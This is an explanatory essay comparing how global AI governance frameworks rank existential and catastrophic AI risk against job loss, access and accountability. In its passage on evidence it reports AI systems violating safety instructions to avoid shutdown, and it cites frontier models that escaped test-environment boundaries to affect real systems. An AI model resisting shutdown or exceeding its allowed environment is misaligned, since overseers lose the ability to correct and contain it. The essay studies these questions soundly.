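# How existential and global catastrophic risk ranks among priorities for global AI governance

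## What counts as an existential or global catastrophic risk?

Global AI governance consists of the laws, standards, talks and scientific assessments that governments, companies and international organisations use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Participants disagree about what it should do first. Some put preventing catastrophe first, up to and including human extinction. Others would start with jobs, fair access to the technology, or institutions that can hold its makers to account. They disagree partly about facts and values, but they also use "catastrophe" and "priority" in different senses, so two people who agree about all the evidence can still rank the risks differently.

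All of these concerns appear in the July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The experts wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. They also warned that AI could displace workers and move wealth from labour to capital unless countries invest in skills and labour-market institutions. They found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The report presents these findings in separate chapters and does not rank them, which fits the Panel's mandate to inform policy but not prescribe it.

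The people who presented the report emphasized different harms. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In the same release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, spoke of displaced workers, wider inequality and communities dependent on systems "built without them in mind".

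The Panel is one of many bodies involved in AI governance. The resolution that created it also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all governments, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Until then, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), international governance of AI had grown mainly out of national and regional initiatives and smaller groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Other efforts include the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, technical standards bodies, a network of national AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of these has authority over the others. The General Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to other forums.

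### Recovery as the dividing line

The standard definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he kept both parts of the definition but specified that he meant the potential for desirable development, so the risk of a civilisation surviving for a very long time in a wretched state could qualify. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. He says this could happen through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

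The definitions differ on whose fate counts, which matters for AI. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which would include AI systems that replaced humanity and flourished, so it is arguable whether their takeover would be an existential catastrophe under his definition. In policy debates, people nearly always mean the fate of humans, and "existential risk" usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

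A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which recovery may still be possible. Writers usually treat existential risks as the worst of these risks.

If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people would die, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Some 7.5 billion would remain, about as many as were alive in 2016. Unless something else went wrong, they would still have farms, power stations, libraries and people who knew how to run them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the Black Death as a historical example of a catastrophic but not existential event. It killed a third of Europe's people, but the population recovered after roughly two centuries.

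The word "may" in the definition matters, though, because the same pandemic could set off a war or a breakdown from which nobody recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break this kind of scenario into steps: an AI-related hazard has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument. Showing that AI could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe does not show that it could cause an existential one, since populations live far apart in very different circumstances and some would probably adapt. Grey and Segerie cite work that puts an extremely low probability on a collapse after which no civilisation ever rebuilds.

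Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic means of regaining it. Permanent disempowerment could happen without an acute disaster or any deaths, and people could remain materially comfortable. One proposed route is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human work and judgement. The number of deaths therefore doesn't determine whether something is an existential catastrophe, and an event that kills 800 million people may not qualify as one.

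An existential catastrophe is defined by permanent loss, but no one can observe in time whether a loss is permanent, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards. Calling a risk existential is therefore always partly a forecast that recovery will fail. People also cannot learn by trial and error from an existential catastrophe, which is why Grey and Segerie argue that such risks demand prevention.

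### How large is a catastrophe?

Below the existential level, the threshold for a "catastrophe" varies widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets the lowest of the three compared here. A 2025 study that asked experts to rate AI risks used a much higher threshold. Forecasting tournaments, in which specialists and practised forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events, have used one far above both.

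| Where the definition comes from | What counts as a catastrophe | Deaths as a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident | 0.0000006% |
| 2025 expert study | More than 1 million deaths, or more than 100 billion dollars of damage | 0.01% |
| Forecasting tournaments | Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 10% |

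The tournament threshold is over 16 million times the Californian one, counted in deaths. The choice of threshold can change how risks rank even when the estimates stay the same. Three invented hazards for the coming decade illustrate this: a cyberattack on hospitals with a 30% chance of killing 200 people, an engineered pandemic with a 2% chance of killing 5 million, and a loss of control over AI with a 0.5% chance of killing a billion. If a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths, the cyberattack is the most likely to cause one. If it means at least 1 million deaths, the pandemic is the most likely. If it means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, only the loss of control could cause one.

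What a definition counts matters as much as its threshold. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected rather than people killed. The 1918 influenza pandemic, another of their examples, meets their definition but would not meet the tournament's, because it killed 50 to 100 million people out of roughly 1.8 billion, or about 3 to 6% of humanity.

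Whether mass unemployment counts as a catastrophe depends almost entirely on the definition. Grey and Segerie include it among the possible catastrophes from AI, which makes sense if the measure is people affected. It could never qualify under SB 53, however severe, because the law requires deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident, and job losses accumulate over years. If the measure is deaths, unemployment counts only if it leads to them. If the measure is dollars, it might qualify quite easily. Two million people who lose jobs paying $50,000 a year lose $100 billion in wages in one year, which is enough to meet the expert study's threshold if lost wages count as damage. A ranking that puts job loss near the bottom may therefore not be comparable with one that puts it near the top, because job loss may not have been eligible in both.

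### Three groups of AI risk

Definitions based on the size of a harm do not specify its cause. The most widely used grouping of risks by cause comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

Bengio and colleagues' first group of risks, malicious use, covers AI-generated scams and sexual imagery, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The second, malfunctions, includes both ordinary unreliability, such as fabricated facts and flawed code, and loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The third group is society-wide effects, which can arise without malicious use or malfunction. They discuss two of these effects, disruption of labour markets and weakening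 of human autonomy, for instance when people stop checking what an AI system tells them.

They call this third group "systemic risks". The EU's AI Act uses the same term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Those risks have more to do with weapons and loss of control than with jobs, so "society-wide effects" is a less confusing name for the third group.

The groups are not based on severity. A romance scam and an engineered pandemic both count as malicious use, and a wrong answer about tax law is in the same group as loss of control. Existential risks can also come from more than one group. Loss of control is the obvious example, but Grey and Segerie also include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, which could result from how societies adopt AI, even if no AI system misbehaves.

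Evidence about some risks in a group also goes out of date faster than evidence about others. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that then-current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By July, the UN Scientific Panel was citing laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Those cases show a tendency under test conditions, but an AI system would need much more than that to become impossible to stop, including access to resources and weak safeguards.

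Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They meant it to complement broader assessments such as the UN Scientific Panel's. The three groups therefore leave out much of the governance agenda.

### Employment concerns and governance concerns

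Employment concerns include economic disruption, meaning a large and rapid loss of jobs, wages or income caused by AI. They also include slower changes: fewer entry-level openings, work that requires less skill or allows less freedom, and a falling labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. The UN Scientific Panel pointed out that governments relying on taxes on labour could also face fiscal trouble if production shifted to capital in a few firms and countries. Its experts treated distribution, meaning who captures the gains and what happens to everyone else, as the central unresolved question in the economics of AI.

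"Governance concerns" is a looser label, covering at least access, accountability, rights and concentrated power.

Access means the ability to use AI and, increasingly, to shape it. The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. It also reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A country that rents a foreign model may have no say over its safeguards or how well it handles the local language.

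Accountability concerns who can check developers' work and who answers for harm. AI companies largely design the safety evaluations for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The rights at stake include privacy, freedom of expression, protection from discrimination, and the chance to contest a decision that an AI system helped make.

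Power concentration, the last of the four, means control of wealth, force or decisions passing to very few people, firms or states. The Panel warned that it could enable authoritarian capture. Governance concerns and existential risk overlap here, since a concentration of power that nobody could ever reverse would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. A government could reasonably seek to limit it for either reason.

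### Four senses of "priority"

In disputes over which aims come first, people also conflate four kinds of priority: a place on the agenda, funding, legal force, and precedence when two aims conflict. An aim can have one of these without the others.

A place on the agenda is the easiest form of priority to grant. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* set out four themes for the Geneva meeting: the social and economic implications of AI, AI divides and access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with accountability and human oversight. Each theme was to get a two-hour session, with the sessions run in parallel pairs. The time allotted therefore does not rank the themes, although a delegation with only one AI expert would have had to prioritize one theme in each pair.

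Governments can avoid choosing between goals when they write an agenda, but not when they allocate money. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the UN Scientific Panel mentioned as one way to help countries pool the computing power, data and talent needed to develop AI. If governments gave generously to the fund but little to safety testing, access would have priority in funding, whatever their communiqués ranked first.

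A third way to rank risks is by the legal force of the rules that address them. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding statutes to codes of ethics and voluntary company pledges. In SB 53, California's legislators imposed duties for catastrophic risk, as they defined it, but none for job loss. By this measure, catastrophic risk ranks first in that statute, even if most Californians worry more about work.

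Priorities are tested most when two aims conflict. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are openly downloadable, poorer countries can adapt the model and no foreign company can withdraw it, but anyone can also remove its safeguards against misuse. A government that wants both wide access and tight control over dangerous capabilities has to choose which to put first, even if it has listed both in a declaration.

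One such conflict, between security and access, came up in April 2026. AI models had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could have used the same ability, so the companies that developed the models chose to withhold them from general release and give access only to selected organisations.

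## How do the main frameworks rank global risks?

Governments need a way to compare harms when setting priorities. Six frameworks are in common use, and they often rank risks differently. Three hypothetical risks for the coming decade illustrate the differences. Their figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts.

| Invented risk | Chance in the decade | Harm if it happens |
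|---|---|---|
| Job loss caused by AI | 50% | 2 trillion dollars |
| AI-aided pandemic | 1% | 50 million deaths |
| Human extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion deaths |

### The likelihood-impact matrix

National risk registers commonly use a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid that scores each risk by how probable and how harmful it is. The matrix is one tool within a broader process, and the best-known standard for that process, ISO 31000, doesn't require it. Under the standard, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares the results with criteria it has chosen, and decides what to do. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts this definition for AI. Under this definition, people have to decide which objectives matter before they can measure a risk.

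The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains how the government assesses risks. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to identify risks, and each risk has an owner, usually a department. The owner describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The owner then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a set period, and its impact across seven categories. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which uses a similar method, the period is five years. Both likelihood and impact get a score from 1 to 5.

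The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page describes a grid that places each risk by likelihood (below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, or above 25%) and impact (from minor to catastrophic). The BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that after the July 2026 update, the most severe risks were a pandemic and a failure of water infrastructure, both with potentially catastrophic impact and a high likelihood.

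Some risks are never scored. A risk owner who sets aside highly unlikely variations of a scenario may well exclude the one in which everyone dies. The method can also omit slow harms, because it needs a scenario that either happens or doesn't. The UK government discussed AI as a chronic risk in its 2023 register and left it off the matrix.

Suppose an analyst does score the three invented risks, applying the UK likelihood bands to a decade. The analyst puts a loss of $2 trillion in impact band 4 and any event that kills millions in band 5, then multiplies the two scores, as many organisations do. Job loss comes first with 20, the pandemic gets 10 and extinction gets 5. (A 1% chance falls on the boundary between two bands, so another analyst could give the pandemic 15. The order would be the same.)

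Ranking risks by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, reverses that order. Deaths can be compared with dollars by valuing each life at $10 million, which is close to the figure US agencies use for American lives. At that rate, a 50% chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $1 trillion, or 100,000 deaths.

| Invented risk | Likelihood score × impact score | Expected loss, in deaths |
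|---|---|---|
| Job loss caused by AI | 5 × 4 = 20 | 100,000 |
| AI-aided pandemic | 2 × 5 = 10 | 500,000 |
| Human extinction | 1 × 5 = 5 | 8 million |

The ranking reverses because the matrix caps the impact score at 5. In this example, extinction is 500 times less likely than the job loss, and its likelihood score is 1 instead of 5. It is also 40,000 times as harmful, but its impact score is only 5 instead of 4. The pandemic also scores 5 on impact, although extinction would kill 160 times as many people. An analyst could fix much of this by using more impact bands, making each impact and likelihood band ten times the size of the one below, and adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. Adding scores on these scales is roughly the same as multiplying likelihood by harm.

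The expected-loss ranking also depends on the value placed on a life and the probability assigned to extinction. If a life is valued at less than $2 million, job loss ranks above the pandemic, and below $125,000 it ranks above extinction too. The probability of extinction matters even more. If the true figure is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss is 80,000 deaths and extinction ranks last. Two careful people can differ by a factor of a hundred on the probability of an event that has never happened, while an error that large would be hard to miss for a familiar hazard such as flooding.

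### Cox's criticisms of the matrix

The capped top band is one of several faults in risk matrices. Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and identified four limitations.

Poor resolution is the limitation that affects the comparison of the pandemic and extinction above. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10%. It can give identical ratings to very different risks.

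A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. This is worst when probability falls as harm rises, a case in which Cox showed that the ratings can be worse than random. Suppose a two-by-two matrix scores probability and harm from 0 to 1, counts each as "high" above 0.5, and rates a hazard "medium" if one of them is high and "low" if neither is. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a harm of 0.05 rates medium, with an expected loss of 0.035. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 rates low, although its expected loss is 0.14, four times as large.

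Many organisations face a mix of frequent small losses and rare large ones, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out. The debate over AI involves a similar mix, since job disruption is likely and extinction is, on most estimates, unlikely.

Cox's other two criticisms concern how people use the grid. First, people can't decide how to allocate money from categories of size, because the categories don't measure what the money would achieve. Second, the scores depend on subjective judgements, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings, especially when its consequences are uncertain. Cox concluded that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them. The UK register's grid doesn't separate risks by size above a certain point. That may not matter much for helping officials and local responders prepare for emergencies, which is the register's purpose,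 but it matters a great deal if someone reads the grid as a ranking of the greatest threats to humanity.

### Perception surveys

A survey avoids the arithmetic by asking people how serious they think each risk is. The best known is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, over 1,300 experts from academia, business, government, international organisations and civil society estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten. The Forum ranked the risks by the resulting scores.

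"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods. Only extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to the Earth's systems, and misinformation ranked higher over ten years. When asked separately which single risk was most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, 4% of respondents chose AI, 2% chose "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", and 18% chose geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and trade wars.

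Neither AI's fifth place nor its 30th place reliably shows whether experts fear an AI catastrophe. The survey has a single AI category, and the World Economic Forum's own chapter on it covers labour markets, society and military uses. Worries about lost jobs and about autonomous weapons would therefore both have raised the same score. The survey also lists unemployment and misinformation separately, although AI could cause either. Respondents are unlikely to know all 33 risks well, so many of the answers on AI presumably came from people with expertise in other fields.

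Respondents may also interpret "likely impact" differently. Some may rate how bad an event would be if it happened, while others may discount for how unlikely it is. For the invented 0.1% chance of extinction, the first group would give the highest possible score and the second might give one of the lowest, so we would learn little about either view from the average.

The United Nations ran a similar survey for its *Global Risk Report* (2025), asking more than 1,100 respondents in 136 countries about 28 risks. The report classed risks as "global vulnerabilities" if respondents considered them important and thought the world was poorly prepared for them. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first among these. Because this ranking takes preparedness into account, a grave risk that institutions already handle well can rank below a smaller one that nobody is handling.

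More specialised surveys can divide AI into separate risks, as the study of 272 experts described by MIT Sloan does. Whoever writes the list still decides which risks can appear in the results. The five risks in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) include AI only in military decision-making, so the list leaves out loss of control over civilian systems and mass unemployment.

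### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Philosophers have mostly started from the kind of harm rather than its probability. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) repeats two of his examples, the thinning of the ozone layer, which is global but endurable, and the genocide of a people, which is terminal but local. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In 2013 Bostrom extended the scope axis to cover future generations and replaced intensity with a finer scale of severity.

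On the 2002 grid, the hypothetical job loss and the hypothetical pandemic both count as global and endurable, and only extinction falls in the worst cell. It would stay there even if its probability fell from 0.1% to one in a trillion, because Bostrom treated probability as a separate variable that the grid leaves out. The grid therefore classifies risks, and it separates losing a great deal from losing everything, a real difference that is not visible in the UK matrix. To rank risks with it, someone has to add probabilities and decide how much worse the worst cell is than its neighbours, which depends largely on how much weight future generations deserve.

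### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Everything so far has measured the size of a problem. A person deciding what to work on, or a foundation with money to give away, needs to know how much good an extra unit of effort would do, which is a different question. The usual method divides it into three factors:

- Importance: the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability: the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
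- Neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar or an extra worker brings.

Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar or worker:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

To apply this to the three invented risks, suppose the world currently spends $100 billion on the job loss, $10 billion on the pandemic and $1 billion on extinction. Suppose also that spending 1% more on either of the first two would remove 0.1% of its expected loss, while spending 1% more on extinction would remove only 0.01%, because nobody is sure what works.

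| Invented risk | Expected loss, in deaths | Rise in resources from an extra 10 million dollars | Share of the loss removed | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss caused by AI | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 1 |
| AI-aided pandemic | 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 50 |
| Human extinction | 8 million | 1% | 0.01% | 800 |

Extinction ranks highest here because it is a large problem and few people fund work to prevent it, even though it is the hardest to make progress on. But if its tractability figure were a hundred times lower, the same $10 million would avert 8 deaths, fewer than if it were spent on the pandemic. The ranking therefore often depends on tractability, which is usually the least certain of the three factors.

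The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has applied the framework for over fifteen years. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the charity's top priority moved from global poverty to factory farming and then to existential risks. It now ranks risks from advanced AI highest, particularly loss of control and power concentration. Much of its case is about neglectedness. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other AI risks. It also argues that engineered pandemics could be more destructive than climate change, which receives more than ten times as much investment.

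The step from "few people work on this" to "an extra person does more good" assumes diminishing returns, meaning that early workers take the best opportunities and leave harder ones to those who come later. This is often true, but it may fail in a very new field, where the first hundred people can achieve little until there are teachers, data and institutions, or when a treaty needs wide support to have any effect. The framework is also better for deciding where to spend a little more money than for dividing a whole budget, because a problem that ranks first for the next $10 million may no longer rank first after receiving $10 billion.

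### Tolerability limits

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a limit on risk and demand action from whoever exceeds it, rather than ranking risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave widely used figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, an imposed risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, and one below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

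This test measures one person's annual chance of dying. A 0.1% chance of extinction in a decade gives every person alive about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, which is at the limit. The pandemic would kill about 0.6% of humanity, which puts each person's risk at around 6 in a million a year, inside the middle zone. The test counts only deaths, so it leaves out job loss.

A limit on individual risk takes no account of how many people die at once, so regulators add limits on large accidents. The Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that kills 8 billion people would be tolerable about once in 800 billion years. The rule was written for industrial sites, and nobody could show that AI, or anything else, meets such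 a limit.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but there is no comparable record for the loss of control over an AI system more capable than its makers. Neither developers nor regulators can therefore show whether such a system is below the risk limit, so the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that a system is below the limit, they can't deploy any system that might be dangerous on this scale. If regulators must show that it is above the limit, the limit has no effect.

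### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and pathways

Disaster planners usually treat risk as the product of a hazard, the people or assets exposed to it, and their vulnerability to harm. An earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard with no exposure. The same earthquake under a city does much less damage if the buildings are strong.

The invented pandemic needs a pathogen (the hazard), people in contact with one another (exposure), and a lack of immunity, vaccines and hospital beds (vulnerability). For the job loss, the hazard is automation, exposure depends on how many workers do tasks that AI can do, and vulnerability depends on savings, unemployment insurance and the chance of finding other work. A government that can't slow the technology can still limit the harm by reducing exposure or vulnerability. This is much harder for extinction through loss of control, because everyone is exposed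 and it isn't clear what would make people less vulnerable to a system they can't stop.

The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identifies 10 hazards, from a list of 302 developed with the UN's disaster office, that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with certain exposures and vulnerabilities. It draws on a literature review, a survey of experts and expert consultations. AI isn't among the 10. The report treats it, like climate change, as a process that could create, modify or amplify other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. That seems more accurate than treating AI as a separate hazard, and it means that a ranking that lists AI separately will understate its risk if some of the harm it causes is counted under pandemics, war or unemployment.

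Pathway modelling adds the order of events. For each of six catastrophic AI risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the steps between them. With weapons risks, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

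- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from a capability or from a failure
- whether humans, AI systems or both cause it
- whether one AI agent or several are involved
- whether the causal path is linear or has feedback loops
- whether it harms people outside the activity
- whether it is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one

Chin's example of a knock-on effect is mass unemployment leading to political instability and societal breakdown. A risk register that lists job loss and conflict separately could easily leave out that link.

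Chin's models contain no probabilities, but an analyst can add them. The invented 1% chance of a pandemic might break down into a 20% chance that someone tries, a 25% chance that they succeed in making the pathogen, and a 20% chance that containment fails. Halving any one of these halves the total, so the analyst can look for the one that is cheapest to halve. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and the total leaves out any route that nobody thought to include in the model.

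### How RAND compared AI with other hazards

The United States has tried to assess AI and other catastrophic hazards together. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, which Willis and colleagues published in 2024.

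The assessment evaluates six hazards on the same questions: how the harm could come about, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is changing, and what anyone could do. It divides consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society (including the economy), and reduced human capability, but does not combine the four into one score. It also counts harms that build up slowly, so severe economic disruption could in principle qualify as a catastrophe.

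| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | Human behaviour is making one more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
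| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Supereruption of a volcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, with gaps on when, where and with what global effects |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |

RAND published no overall ranking, and Willis and colleagues did not focus on probabilities, for two reasons. The evidence on several hazards was so thin that they would have had little confidence in any estimate, and the hazards arise in such different ways that they thought a single number for each would leave out more than it conveyed. They warned readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability. That mistake is easy to make with a matrix, because an official who has no evidence about a risk may be tempted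 to put it in the bottom band.

Instead, they charted the hazards by geographic extent and quality of evidence. AI that escapes human direction is among the global risks with weak evidence. They matched the kind of response to a hazard's position on the chart, with detailed plans where the evidence is good, and research and strategies that would hold up in many different futures where it is weak. AI was the only one of the six hazards for which they listed no technical or logistical measures, and they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible outcomes were too uncertain.

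Giving no probabilities is an honest way to handle ignorance, but an official who has read the whole assessment still can't say whether the next million dollars should go to AI or to asteroids. Any choice will imply some view of those probabilities. A rough estimate with wide error bars might have been more useful than none, particularly for comparing hazards whose probabilities differ by factors of thousands.

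The evidence on AI has also grown since 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group led from Beijing and Cambridge, cites cases where frontier models went beyond the intended boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. The group is still uncertain how likely catastrophic and existential risks are and what conditions could trigger them.

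Like RAND, the World Internet Conference group avoided numbers. It sorted situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and the time left to intervene, while consequences depend on reach, duration and reversibility. The group matched each combination to a type of response. Fast-spreading but localised harms, such as many kinds of fraud, call for rapid containment. Effects that build up gradually, as the group says those on employment do, call for long-term monitoring and support for people changing jobs. Where harm could be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the group says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep the means to shut systems down.

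Under this scheme, nobody has to decide whether jobs matter more than extinction, because each gets a different kind of policy. That works as long as the policies don't compete for the same money, staff or political attention.

### What each framework suits and hides

Analysts can use the frameworks together. For example, they can use probabilities from a pathway model to estimate expected loss, then use that estimate in the three-factor formula to compare ways of spending extra money. But a ranking made for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another.

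| Framework | What it suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-impact matrix | Preparing one country for sudden emergencies | Differences within the top impact band, and slow harms |
| Perception survey | Tracking what informed people worry about | Which harm they had in mind, and how likely they thought it was |
| Grid of scope and severity | Separating permanent losses from recoverable ones | Probability |
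| Importance, tractability and neglectedness | Placing a small amount of extra money or work | How priorities change as spending grows, and who bears the harm |
| Tolerability limits | Regulating activities with measurable failure rates | Harms other than death, and the order of risks on the same side of the limit |
| Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and pathways | Finding places to intervene | Total size, unless every step has a number, and routes nobody has drawn |

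## Should preventing extinction outrank harms that are already happening?

Most of the comparisons so far counted only people alive when disaster strikes, such as the 8 billion who would die in the invented extinction scenario. Many philosophers think this leaves out almost all of the loss, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive now, but it could be a million times worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards.

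If the second way of counting is right, preventing extinction outranks almost everything else a government does. But there is also a more modest case for spending more on catastrophic risk, based only on the interests of people alive today.

### The argument from future generations

Bostrom's 2013 paper and Ord's *The Precipice* both defend versions of this argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Future people matter as much as people alive today.
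2. It is a great loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.
3. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, and their lives will be good on the whole.
4. An existential catastrophe would prevent or ruin almost all of those lives.
5. People today can make such a catastrophe less likely.
6. The best action is the one with the highest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up.

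Those who put preventing extinction first conclude that even a very small cut in existential risk does more good than almost anything else, including relieving harms that are already happening.

Bostrom put numbers on this. His most cautious estimate ignores space settlement and digital minds. It supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, which makes 10^16 lives. He then considered a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8, or 1 in 100 million:

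10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives = 100 million lives

So a project with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction would be worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain, more than died in the Second World War.

Bostrom concluded from this that people trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok" and didn't claim that it always holds. If a government adopted it, employment policy would matter only as far as it changed the chance of an existential catastrophe.

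Ord relies less than Bostrom on counting future people. He also appeals to the deaths of people alive now, and to a debt to earlier generations, whose work would be wasted if the present one let humanity end. Someone who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic can therefore still think extinction is especially bad, though without the arithmetic it's harder to say how much worse it is than other harms.

Even people who accept all six premises can reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the Oxford research group Forethought, gives an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it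 has one of 95. Maxipok still recommends accepting it, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts under that rule.

Bostrom's defence is that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, so little matters except which kind humanity gets. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could produce almost any society, from the worst to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. I find this reply convincing. It gives people who care most about the distant future a reason to care also about who holds power and which institutions become permanent. It gives them less reason to care about employment policy, since most job losses don't last for centuries.

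### A case that counts only people alive now

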